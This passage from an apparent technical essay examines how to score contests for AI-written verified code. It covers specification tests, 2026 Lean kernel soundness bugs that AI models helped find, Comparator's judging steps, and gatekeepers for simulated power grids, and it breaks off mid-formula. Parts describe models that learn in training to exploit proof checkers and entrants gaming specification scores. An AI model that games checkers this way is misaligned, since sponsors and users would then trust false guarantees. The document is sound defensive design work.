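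The 1.9% figure overstates the problem, because a sensible postcondition written directly into the program also fails the check. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. The prompt is a plausible cause, because its worked example contained no postcondition, only sample results that Dafny assumes to be true during verification, and the model produced similar programs.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system required the connection between proof and specification, but 229 of its 1,545 fully verified Rust programs (14.8%) still failed hidden tests on problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The translation into Rust or faulty tests may have caused some of these failures. Those causes less easily explain why only 535 (41%) of the 1,316 programs that were fully verified *and* passed the hidden tests also passed a separate set of checks on the specification.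 So a correct program with a valid proof often comes with a specification that doesn't match the task.

### Scoring with test cases

The simplest way to score a specification is to test it on concrete cases that someone has already labeled. It should accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Correct outputs are easy to get, because any working program produces them. Useful wrong outputs are harder to find, since a random wrong answer is usually so far off that even a poor specification rejects it.

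Agarwal and colleagues took tests from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can try to break one another's programs with an input known as a "hack". If the site rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test of the precondition. If the input is valid, the site's checker has judged the attacked program's output, and that output becomes a labelled test of the postcondition. The resulting benchmark has 581 tasks. Verus specifications can't normally be run, so Agarwal and colleagues also extended a tool that turns them into ordinary Rust code.

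Each AI agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, and saw three sample cases, all of which the specification should accept. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. If the organisers had tested only whether specifications accept what they should, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. Most of the difficulty was in writing the specifications rather than in programming. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary code for 187 problems where its specification was faulty, and it solved 153 of them in Python.

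*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) generated wrong outputs for 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. An AI model wrote plausible but flawed versions of each correct program, a tool made small random edits to the code, and any more wrong outputs that were needed came from changing correct outputs directly. Each problem has on average about 246 right outputs and 2,250 wrong ones. For preconditions, which are usually simple, the judge instead tries to prove that the entrant's version is equivalent to the reference. Human experts take over when that proof fails or when a postcondition can't be turned into runnable code.

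#### How entrants could beat the tests

An entrant who has seen the tests can write a specification that just lists them, so the tests have to stay hidden. They also have to cover inputs as well as outputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one in its test suite, but admits none of the inputs it should. Proving that a program meets this specification guarantees nothing about how the program handles those inputs.

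Tests are also bad at catching postconditions that are too strong. Suppose the task is to sort people by age, and the order of people of the same age doesn't matter. A specification that requires them to keep their original order is too strong. But the organiser's correct outputs come from one reference program, and if that program happens to keep the original order, the specification passes every test. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by making 943 small changes to good specifications, each known to strengthen or weaken a condition. Its tests caught 81.8% of the changes overall but none of the 72 that made a postcondition stronger. This matters less if the entrant also has to supply a program that meets the stronger postcondition, but it still hurts anyone who later has to write another program to the same specification.

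Another test is to check whether verification fails on a program with a known bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a failure is ambiguous. The specification may have caught the bug, or it may be contradictory or too strong, in which case a correct program would fail too. DeepMind's proofs that old Signal bugs violated a security theorem don't have this ambiguity.

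#### Harder tests

Organisers can search specifically for wrong outputs that faulty specifications would accept. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several older AI models write specifications for each of the 189 Lean tasks in Verina. A stronger model then wrote programs that satisfied those specifications but gave wrong answers, and each wrong answer became a new test. For the sorting task, if a specification required only a sorted list of the right length, the stronger model could write a program that returns [1, 1, 1], and that output would be added to the tests.

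Verina originally had an average of about 13 wrong outputs and fewer than one invalid input per task. The enlarged version has 1,114 wrong outputs and 119 invalid inputs per task. Building it cost $58.89 in model fees, which any sponsor could afford. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right.

| Test suite | Code | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 97.5 | 57.2 |
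| Verina, original tests | 96.8 | 68.8 |
| Verina, tests by Bai and colleagues | 86.2 | 44.4 |

The harder tests cut the specification score by 24 percentage points, or more than a third, and the code score by 11. Bai and colleagues conclude that writing specifications is fundamentally harder for current models than writing code. That may be true, but the size of the drop is weak evidence for it. They selected the new wrong outputs precisely because AI-written specifications had accepted them, so specification scores were bound to suffer most. The levels are more informative than the drop: in every row, the same model is much worse at specifications than at code. (GPT-5.5 dates from spring 2026, and newer models presumably do better at both.)

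The method needs a trusted reference program and precondition. As described, it also counts as wrong any output that differs from the reference program's, so tasks with several right answers would need separate treatment.

In a contest, rivals could replace the stronger model. Each entrant would publish a specification and try to write bad programs that satisfy everyone else's. Entrants have a reason to try hard, and a proof checker can confirm that a bad program meets the specification, but someone still has to confirm that the program's answer is wrong.

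### Proving that two specifications agree

Tests can't cover every input, but a proof can. Suppose the organiser has a reference specification with precondition $P_0$ and postcondition $Q_0$. Wang and colleagues compare an entrant's $P$ and $Q$ with it by asking Verus to prove four implications:

$$P_0 \Rightarrow P, \quad Q \Rightarrow Q_0 \qquad \text{(together: not too weak)}$$

$$P \Rightarrow P_0, \quad Q_0 \Rightarrow Q \qquad \text{(together: not too strong)}$$

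The sorting specification that requires all items to be different fails $P_0 \Rightarrow P$, because the reference allows the input [2, 1, 2] and the entrant's version doesn't. The specification that requires only a sorted output of the right length fails $Q \Rightarrow Q_0$, because it accepts the output [1, 1, 1] for the input [3, 1, 2]. If all four implications hold, the two specifications are equivalent on every input.

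The study covered 762 Rust tasks and 7,081 AI-written files that Verus had accepted. Only 42.3% of the files passed all three of the study's checks: the comparison with the reference, a set of tests, and a search for empty preconditions and postconditions. The tests alone rejected 23.6%. Of the files that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. In one task, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection. The generated specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but didn't require it to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9].

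A proof can fail even when the specification has no fault, though. Verus may have run out of time, or the proof may have failed only on inputs that the precondition excludes anyway. For 2,083 files, or 29% of those accepted, a failed implication was the only sign of trouble. Sending every such case in a contest to a human would take a lot of reviewers' time. It would be better to publish the reference after entries close and let entrants prove the equivalence themselves. They know their own specifications and can use the same AI provers that wrote their other proofs, and the organiser would only have to run the checker.

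Entrants can do little to cheat this comparison if the reference specification is correct and stays secret until the comparison is run. Its correctness is a real worry. Wang and colleagues found likely defects in 36 of the 61 reference specifications they had picked out as suspicious, though that rate is little guide to the other 701. One of the 36, for a program that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the answer to be in the array. Eleven accepted files, from five models, included that requirement and failed the comparison because of it. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, ten of the eleven proved equivalent to it. In a contest, eleven correct entries would have lost their points because of the organiser's mistake.

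### Counting hidden requirements

An organiser may prefer to write a list of separate requirements and count how many the entrant's specification captures. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* for 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model sees only a plain-language request and the form the function must take. It first writes a specification, which is then frozen, and then writes a program that must verify against it.

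Suppose the hidden list has $M$ clauses $g_1, \dots, g_M$. The score for the specification is

$$A = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{Covered}(g_m).$$

If $g_m$ is a promise about the result, $\text{Covered}(g_m)$ is 1 when some group of the entrant's clauses logically implies $g_m$, and 0 otherwise. If $g_m$ is a precondition, it must instead imply the entrant's clauses. This lets the entrant promise more than the organiser asked but not require more of the input.

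For sorting, the list might be "the output is sorted", "it is as long as the input" and "each value occurs as often as in the input". A specification with only the first two has $A = 2/3$. That looks respectable for a specification that accepts [1, 1, 1] as the sorted form of [3, 1, 2]. Qian and colleagues therefore count a task as solved only if the specification covers every clause and the program verifies. With $C = 1$ for a program that verifies and $C = 0$ otherwise, the final score is

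$$J = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C = 1 \text{ and } A = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Across four models without repair, 71.0% of programs passed verification, but only 44.1% of tasks counted as solved. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved the best result, 65.5%, using a system that first extracts the requirements from the request and later repairs failed proofs.

This scoring is automatic and needs no AI judge, but it is sensitive to wording. In a task about removing the last item of a list, a specification that stated the result in a single equation got credit for two of three clauses. Another version, which appears to mean the same thing but spelled out the new length and the unchanged items, got credit for all three. Entrants would soon learn to write in whatever style scores well.

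The formula, as Qian and colleagues print it, also has a loophole. The scorer may choose whichever group of the entrant's clauses suits a given target and ignore the rest. So an entrant could add the precondition "false" to a perfect specification. Every target would still be covered, but any program would verify. The benchmark's software may block this in a way the formula doesn't show. A contest could close the loophole by requiring that the organiser's preconditions, taken together, imply *all* of the entrant's preconditions.

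### Experts and AI judges as reviewers

Experts miss a lot when they review specifications. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. It requires that every item in the result occur in both arrays and that no item appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated test with altered outputs revealed that an empty list satisfies it whatever the arrays contain. The test also found other errors in the same collection of specifications that the reviewers had missed.

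Xie and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale. After experts had reviewed their reference specifications, tests showed that 60 of the postconditions were too weak. One accepted [−9, −8] as the output of a program that should return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. Such gaps are easy to miss because a reader who knows what the program should do fills them in without noticing. A reassuring name like `MaxCorrect` probably makes them even easier to miss, and an entrant could choose such names on purpose.

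AI judges are cheaper, but when Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it passed 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be faulty. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model decides whether the translation and the request guarantee the same thing. Because the translator hasn't seen the request, it can't use it to fill in gaps in the specification, as a human reader might. An organiser would have to remove comments and rename everything before translation, because an entrant could use comments or names to tell the translator what to write.

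An AI judge that misses a quarter of the faults shouldn't decide who gets the prize money. Human reviewers could still save time by using its output to choose where to look first.

### Is formalising intent the real grand challenge?

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the field should treat "intent formalization", the translation of what people want into specifications that a computer can check, as a grand challenge in its own right. For example, if asked to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person might want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might want every repeated number removed, leaving [1, 3, 4]. An AI model will pick one reading and write code that looks fine. Lahiri thinks that as people read less of the code that AI writes, formal specifications become the only check that can keep up. Verification tools are already good, but they need a specification to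 check the code against.

A complete specification isn't always necessary. Lahiri describes a range from a few test cases, to conditions checked while the program runs, to full logical specifications, to special-purpose languages from which a tool generates correct code. Some early results are encouraging. AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. A system called 3DGen turned the prose of internet standards into verified parsers for 20 network formats.

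The result most relevant to a contest comes from TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

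An obvious objection to making this the goal of a prize is that Hoare wanted a grand challenge to be testable, and Lahiri concedes that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. Every automatic score described above depends on something that somebody already trusts, whether labelled outputs, a reference program, a reference specification or a list of clauses. A sponsor could therefore score the entries only if it already had a trusted specification, in which case it wouldn't need to pay for another one.

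The objection is correct about the scores. Of the checks above, only those for empty preconditions and postconditions work without a trusted reference, and they flagged just 104 of 7,081 files in the study by Wang and colleagues. But the objection is less serious than it looks, because the trusted reference can be much smaller than a specification. A user who couldn't write the formal definition of "shared elements" can easily say whether [2, 2] is the right answer.

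A sponsor can also run the contest as an exam for tools that write specifications, using problems for which the organiser secretly has a good reference specification. The sponsor wants a tool that will write good specifications for problems nobody has specified yet, and doesn't need the ones that win the exam. This works to the extent that skill on the exam carries over to real work, and there isn't much evidence so far that it does. The benchmarks consist of small self-contained functions, and Lahiri lists the move to real software, with its side effects and concurrency, as an open problem.

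Intent formalisation could work as a contest between tools. It is a poor fit for a contest to specify one particular system, such as Signal, because there is no known correct answer to score entries against. For physical safety, even the test problems for a contest between tools would be hard to write, because nobody has a list of the right outputs for a car near a pedestrian.

### A scoring rule for a contest

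A contest could reasonably adopt the all-or-nothing rule of Qian and colleagues, with stricter conditions. A task would earn credit only if all of the following hold:

1. The proof checker accepts the program against exactly the specification that the entrant submitted and froze before the coding began.
2. The specification admits every input that the organiser's precondition admits.
3. It accepts every right output in a hidden test suite and excludes every wrong one, including wrong outputs that rival entrants contribute.
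4. If the organiser has a reference specification, the entrant proves equivalence to it after its release, or persuades a panel that the difference is harmless or that the reference is wrong.

Multiplying the conditions matters because averaging the scores for code and specification would let an entrant collect half the points by submitting programs with empty specifications and verifying all of them.

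The rule will produce low scores at first. GPT-5.5, with a single attempt per problem, wrote an adequate specification for 57.2% of the problems in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, but got the specification, code and proof all right for only 6.8%. Programs are also harder to verify against fuller specifications. When Qian and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.7 extract the requirements for their Rust tasks before writing the specification, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but programs that verified fell from 91 to 60 out of 100, and tasks solved fell from 57 to 43. Entrants will therefore specify as little as they think the judge will accept, so the hidden tests and clauses have to cover everything the sponsor cares about.

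This rule still depends on people for several jobs. Before the contest, someone must write the request in plain language and either make sure it has only one reasonable reading or accept several. Someone must also write or approve the reference. During the contest, a panel must hear appeals.

The panel should also read the winning specifications, because an entrant can get past every automatic check by writing a specification that merely restates the program, in effect "the output is whatever this code computes". The proof is then trivial, and any bug that the hidden tests miss is in both the program and the specification. For a similar reason, Xie and colleagues had their reviewers check every specification for needless implementation detail.

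That much reading is manageable for small tasks, because the median specification in their benchmark is 26 lines long. In DeepMind's Signal work, people have to trust roughly 26,000 lines. No panel will read that much with equal care, so the organisers will have to decide in advance which parts people read closely and pay for the time it takes.

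## Keeping the proof checker reliable as a judge

Every scoring rule for verified code first requires that the proof checker accept the proof. A single soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of something false, could allow an entrant to win every prize in a contest, because anything follows from a contradiction. An entrant who can get the checker to accept $0 = 1$ needs only another line or two to "prove" that an SSH server or a compression library meets its specification.

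### Why prizes put pressure on a checker

Mathematicians had little reason to look for checker bugs, because they formalise a theorem to find out whether it is true, and a proof that works only because of a bug doesn't show that. Ordinary proofs also rarely run the faulty code. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second checker for Lean, observes that soundness bugs are rare and mostly come from errors that the developer never thought of and nobody tested for.

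Prize money gives entrants a reason to search those places, and AI makes the search easier. An entrant may even cheat unknowingly, by submitting a proof from a model that learned in training to exploit the checker. Lean's official guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, already puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

### The bugs of 2026

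In March 2026 a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to look for proofs of falsehood in proof assistants. The search found seven in Rocq, a widely used proof assistant formerly called Coq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but one was found there about four months later.

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a program inside the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already worked. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs.

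Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, published three days later, was more serious. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's AI-assisted disproof passed both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

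The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length, identifies two unrelated bugs as the cause. The official kernel skipped a check on some of the arguments when one data type was nested inside another. nanoda made that check, but a different check in nanoda was incomplete, and the proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place the kernel skipped. nanoda's bug had been public for about a week and was already fixed in the current version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

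(Kumar co-wrote a competing checker and used the stunt to help launch a company built on it. That is a reason to discount the publicity, though the bug was real.)

More fixes followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes of 10 August, lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator with only the official kernel. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more, which OpenAI's internal models had found, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes of 21 August:

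- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions. It now stores each result separately.
- A test for whether an expression is a proposition gave an answer in cases where it should have rejected the expression.
- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory and corrupt the kernel's data.

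That makes eight faults in a month that could have let somebody prove a false statement. The August release also replaced an outdated library for arithmetic on large numbers, which had its own bugs. By mid-September, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the kernel was also re-checking rules that it generates itself and had previously accepted without checking.

Trail of Bits found a fault of another kind, also with the help of an AI model. Lean's compiled code and its logic gave different results for a function that cuts strings, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. Such a proof has to assume that the compiler is right, and this assumption appears as an extra axiom, so a judge who checks the list of axioms will catch it.

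Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening" (Brossard 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). Switching to another proof assistant would not solve the problem. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the same case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle. The number of bugs found in a checker also depends on how hard people have looked, so Lean's record over the summer is weak evidence that it is worse than its rivals.

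### How Comparator judges an entry

In 2025 Rute (2025) asked for a Lean checker that people could safely use for AI-generated proofs and proof bounties. The Lean FRO then built Comparator, originally for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes roughly these steps:

1. The organiser writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and lists the axioms that entrants may use. The entrant supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
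2. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the entrant's code can reach. This is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean builds it.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the result to an inert file, which contains definitions, theorems and proofs but nothing that can run.
4. Comparator checks that the theorem in the exported file matches the organiser's, along with every definition that the statement depends on. An entrant who has quietly redefined "sorted" to mean "any list" fails here.
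5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It runs the official kernel on the exported file, and nanoda as well if the organiser has switched that on.

Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, explained the least obvious step, the export, in a discussion that Rute started (*FRO's new verifier*, 2025). Lean's ordinary compiled files contain memory addresses, and a program that reads such a file follows them without checking them. A doctored file could therefore take over the judge and make it print "accept". If the judge reads only the exported file, an attacker who takes over the exporting program can still send it only data.

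These precautions make checking slower. Böving's example, a recent proof about an Erdős problem, took 20 seconds to check on one processor core. That is too slow for training, where a model may produce thousands of attempts, but Rute warned that models trained with quicker, weaker checks would learn to exploit them. A contest checks each entry only a few times, so it has no good reason to use a weaker check.

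Comparator still relies on the organiser to take precautions. If an organiser opens an entry on the judging machine before running Comparator, even just to read it, the entry's code could alter the challenge file, so each entry should get a fresh machine. The sandbox can also have security holes, and the documentation already includes a workaround for one.

A different limit matters more for verified code. In a pure proof contest, entrants supply only proofs, but in vericoding they also supply a program, which Lean treats as a definition. Comparator checks that the definition has the right name and type, but can't tell whether it is the kind of answer the organiser wanted. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to prove "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if $X$", where the entrant is supposed to replace $X$ with "true" or "false". An entrant can instead define $X$ as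 the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a human, whenever entrants supply definitions. For programs, the specification provides most of that check.

### Why a second checker helps less than it seems to

According to Comparator's documentation, if an organiser switches on nanoda, only one of the two checkers has to be correct. That is true, and it makes a second checker sound like a very strong defence.

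A second checker is a safeguard against honest mistakes. If each checker accepts one faulty proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 100 million.

An entrant who wants the prize money doesn't submit random mistakes, though. They can look for a bug in each checker separately and then write one proof that uses both. If finding a bug costs $c_1$ for the first checker and $c_2$ for the second, then getting a false proof past both costs about

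$$c_1 + c_2$$

plus the work of combining them. The costs add, while the probabilities for honest mistakes multiply. If each search costs $20,000 in model fees, a second checker raises the price of cheating from $20,000 to a little over $40,000, which will not deter someone trying to win a million. Kumar's proof showed that the combining step is feasible, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notice that came with the fix, warns that other proofs could do the same.

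If two checkers share a bug, a single search is enough to find it in both. The table shows which checkers had each of four bugs from the summer, according to the postmortem and the August release notes. It includes lean4lean, the checker from the 2024 paper.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped check in nested types (Collatz) | Yes | No, but an older version had another bug that the same proof used | Yes |
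| Comparisons that depended on order | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Test for propositions | Yes | Yes | Developers believe not |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Yes | No | Probably, because it is written in Lean |

Pairing the official kernel with nanoda would have missed the third bug, and pairing it with lean4lean would have missed the first and probably the fourth. In hindsight, nanoda and lean4lean were the best pair, since at least one would have caught each bug. But this depends on nanoda being up to date. An organiser who ran all three checkers on 25 July, with a copy of nanoda from a week or so earlier, would probably have accepted the disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

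lean4lean overlaps with the official kernel because its developers derived it directly from the kernel's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". The shared bug in nanoda is more worrying, because Bailey wrote nanoda separately and in another language. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can easily overlook the same case.

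### Testing many checkers against known bugs

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests and ranks Lean checkers, makes it easier to choose a good panel. Breitner (2026) counted five checkers there in February. By late November, the site listed 36, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX.

Each checker receives the same exported files: 97 invalid proofs that it should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases with no required answer. Checkers are ranked first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject. This order is also right for a prize judge, because a wrong rejection is easier to put right than a wrong payment, which the organiser may never recover.

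In that round, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted no invalid proofs, though some of them declined to judge certain files. The other nine each accepted between one and six. These results are encouraging, but the tests can only contain kinds of errors that somebody has already thought of. Several of the 36 entries are also versions of the same program, so fewer than 36 distinct programs were tested.

An organiser who requires every checker on a large panel to accept a proof will turn away honest entrants. In the same round lean4lean accepted no invalid proofs, but it rejected seven of the 150 valid ones. It would be better to let one rejection stop the payment and start an investigation, without disqualifying the entry.

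### Proving the checker correct

Developers can try to prove that one checker is correct instead of running more of them. This is also an aim of the lean4lean project, in which volunteers led by Mario Carneiro are writing a proof in Lean that the checker follows the rules of Lean's logic. The work is unfinished, and nested data types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts without a formal treatment.

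Verification is further along in the HOL family of proof assistants, which uses a simpler logic than Lean's. *Candle* (2025) presents a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light that Kumar helped develop. Under its correctness theorem, which covers the machine code that runs, every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. Users must still trust the hardware and whatever checked Candle's own proof, but a bug like the missing check in Lean's kernel would have made the correctness theorem impossible to prove.

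Candle can't check Lean proofs directly because the two systems use different logics. Organisers could require entries in HOL Light, but would then lose Lean's large libraries and the tools that translate Rust into Lean. Breitner is developing an intermediate option, lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from simpler ones and checks the result. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from the order-dependent comparisons.

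### A wager on whether experts would notice

If a false proof gets past every checker, people may still spot it. Two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, made a public bet on this in late summer 2026, with $256 going to the winner's chosen charity. Max wins if, within a year, all of the following happen:

- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum.
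- It takes them at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, whether because of a bug or because of a subtly wrong specification.

Max, who has worked on both formal methods and cybersecurity, argues that AI companies have an incentive to train models against proof assistants, because correct answers are easy to score, and that this training keeps producing models that cheat. Max doubts that all of the bugs OpenAI reported came from deliberate searches; some may have turned up when a model cheated in training. Max expects that as models improve, their tricks will get past a first look by human experts. Max also mentions hardware attacks, which reading Lean code would not reveal.

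Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean extensions for a living, agrees that more bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but thinks the tricks are brittle. Lean lets experts inspect a proof in many ways, and a false proof has to look normal in all of them. The Collatz proof did not, because Lean reports an error if its faulty definition is written out as ordinary source code and fed back in, before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean also has to call certain unusual functions, which a text search can find. The exported file lets experts study a suspicious proof without running the entrant's code. Thomas worries most about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof, and concedes having said little about faulty specifications.

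Thomas has the better argument about famous theorems. Nobody was going to accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture without checking it, and people who examined Kumar's proof could tell that it was a cheat. (Three days did pass between its publication and the bug report, so 48 hours is not an absurdly long time.) But most contest entries would not get that scrutiny. A false theorem about one internal function of a cryptographic library looks just like the thousands of true ones around it, and it will not attract a crowd of experts. Thomas winning the bet should therefore not reassure sponsors much.

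### Rules for a contest

Organisers should publish the exact version of everything in the judging system: Lean, the exporting program, Comparator, each checker on the panel, and the arithmetic library. Entrants can then run the same judge at home and know that a valid proof will pass. But a version that stays fixed for a year will accumulate publicly known bugs, and the Collatz case shows how little time an attacker needs. The published versions should therefore determine what entrants must submit, but organisers should pay only if the proof also passes on the newest versions.

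The organiser should keep every accepted entry's exported file and re-check it after each fix to any checker. Rebuilding the original source can fail even when the proof is valid, because new releases of Lean change how its proof-writing tools behave. The exported file avoids most of this problem because those tools have already run. A fix can still make a checker reject a valid proof. For example, the August release set a default limit on the size of numbers in a proof, which a judge can raise if a legitimate entry needs larger ones. An entrant whose proof fails should have a fixed period to repair it, and in a race for first place the entry should be dated from the repaired version.

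Re-checking proofs takes little computing time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the fastest checker in the Arena takes about one minute. Re-checking 200 entries of that size with the official kernel would take roughly 112 hours of processor time, which the organiser can spread over several machines.

Sponsors should wait before paying, perhaps for 90 days. In 2026 a sponsor who paid on 24 July would have missed seven of the summer's eight fixes, while one who waited until late October would have had all of them. The delay only helps if people are looking for bugs, so organisers should pay for that work separately.

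The size of this second reward follows from what a dishonest entrant could earn. Let $W$ be the prize and $q$ the chance that a false proof goes unnoticed until the money arrives. Someone who has found a bug and cares only about money will do better by reporting it if the reward $B$ satisfies

$$B > qW.$$

For a prize of $1 million and a 5% chance of getting away with it, $B$ has to exceed $50,000. More checkers and a longer delay lower $q$, and so lower the reward the sponsor has to offer. The formula leaves out the risk that somebody else reports the bug first, which is another reason to report early. The reward should cover only the pinned versions of the checkers on the panel. Otherwise people could plant bugs in an obscure checker and get paid for finding them.

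Bug reports need a private channel, or rivals will learn how to cheat before the fix is ready. Brossard pointed out that Lean did not have one in early August 2026. The organiser should pass each report straight to the checker's developers, suspend payments until they release a fix, and then add a test based on the bug to the Arena. Sponsors can also pay for the developers' time. According to Lean's news page, Amazon's automated reasoning group did so in July with the largest single donation the Lean FRO had ever received.

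## Contests for verified gatekeepers in simulated physical systems

A proof that a power grid stays within its limits is only as good as the equations and records behind it, even if the proof checker is perfect. A contest in physical safety therefore has to test how well a guarantee holds when its model is somewhat wrong, and organisers can do this in simulation without endangering anyone. The obvious entry is a gatekeeper, like the one between the AI system and the car's pedals.

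### One decision on a power grid

Suppose two lines bring electricity to a town that uses 120 megawatts (MW). Each line carries 60 MW and can safely carry up to 100 MW. An AI system that helps run the grid proposes switching one line off for repairs. The gatekeeper applies the proposal to its model of the grid, computes that the other line would carry all 120 MW, and rejects the proposal. The AI system then proposes having a local generator supply 30 MW before the line is switched off. The remaining line would carry 90 MW, which is within its limit.

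That alone is not enough, because demand might then rise faster than anyone can respond. So the gatekeeper also takes into account a backup controller, a simple verified program that can take over. Suppose demand can rise by up to 4 MW a minute and the backup controller needs two minutes to start another generator. The load on the line would rise from 90 MW to at most 98 MW before that generator starts, so the gatekeeper allows the action. If the AI system had proposed running the local generator at only 25 MW, the load would have started at 95 MW and might have reached 103 MW. The gatekeeper would reject that plan, even though it breaks no limit at first.

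ARIA's 2024 programme thesis gives the general rule. Before each action, the gatekeeper must establish that the backup controller will very likely be able to return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over immediately, and the check from the previous step guarantees that it can return the system to safety. The proof is by induction. If a rescue is possible now and the gatekeeper allows only actions that keep it possible, then a rescue is always possible.

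Engineers call such designs Simplex architectures. *ADMITBench* (2026), which applies the idea to AI advice for industrial plants, notes that one version works even when nobody can see inside the main controller. A contest could therefore let any AI system make the proposals, including one trying to cause a blackout.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a simpler gatekeeper that looks only one step ahead, on a standard test grid with five generators and 20 lines. A random source, set to favour dangerous actions, made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials, and the gatekeeper released none of them. This shows only that the program follows its own rule, because Rafy used the same model as the gatekeeper to decide which actions were unsafe. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the gatekeeper accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. In the town, this would be like the gatekeeper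 allowing 90 MW on a line that can carry only 80 MW.

### How a certificate bounds the risk

Demand and weather are partly random, so a guarantee about a grid usually has to be a probability. One way to prove it is with a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the safety property. Here the certificate is a function $V$ that gives each state $x$ of the system a danger score. It has to satisfy

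$$V(x) \ge 0 \text{ in every state}, \qquad V(x) \ge 1 \text{ in every unsafe state},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le V(x_t) \text{ in every safe state}.$$

The last condition means the score never rises on average from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state $x_0$ is at most $V(x_0)$.

To see why, we can freeze the system when it first becomes unsafe. The average score still never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most $V(x_0)$. Frozen cases score at least 1 and all others at least 0, so the share of frozen cases can't exceed $V(x_0)$.

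As an example, let $m$ be the spare capacity of a line in whole megawatts. Suppose that each minute $m$ falls by 1 with probability 1/3 and rises by 1 with probability 2/3, and that the line is unsafe when $m$ reaches 0. Then $V = 2^{-m}$ is a certificate. It is never negative, it equals 1 at $m = 0$, and its average after one step is

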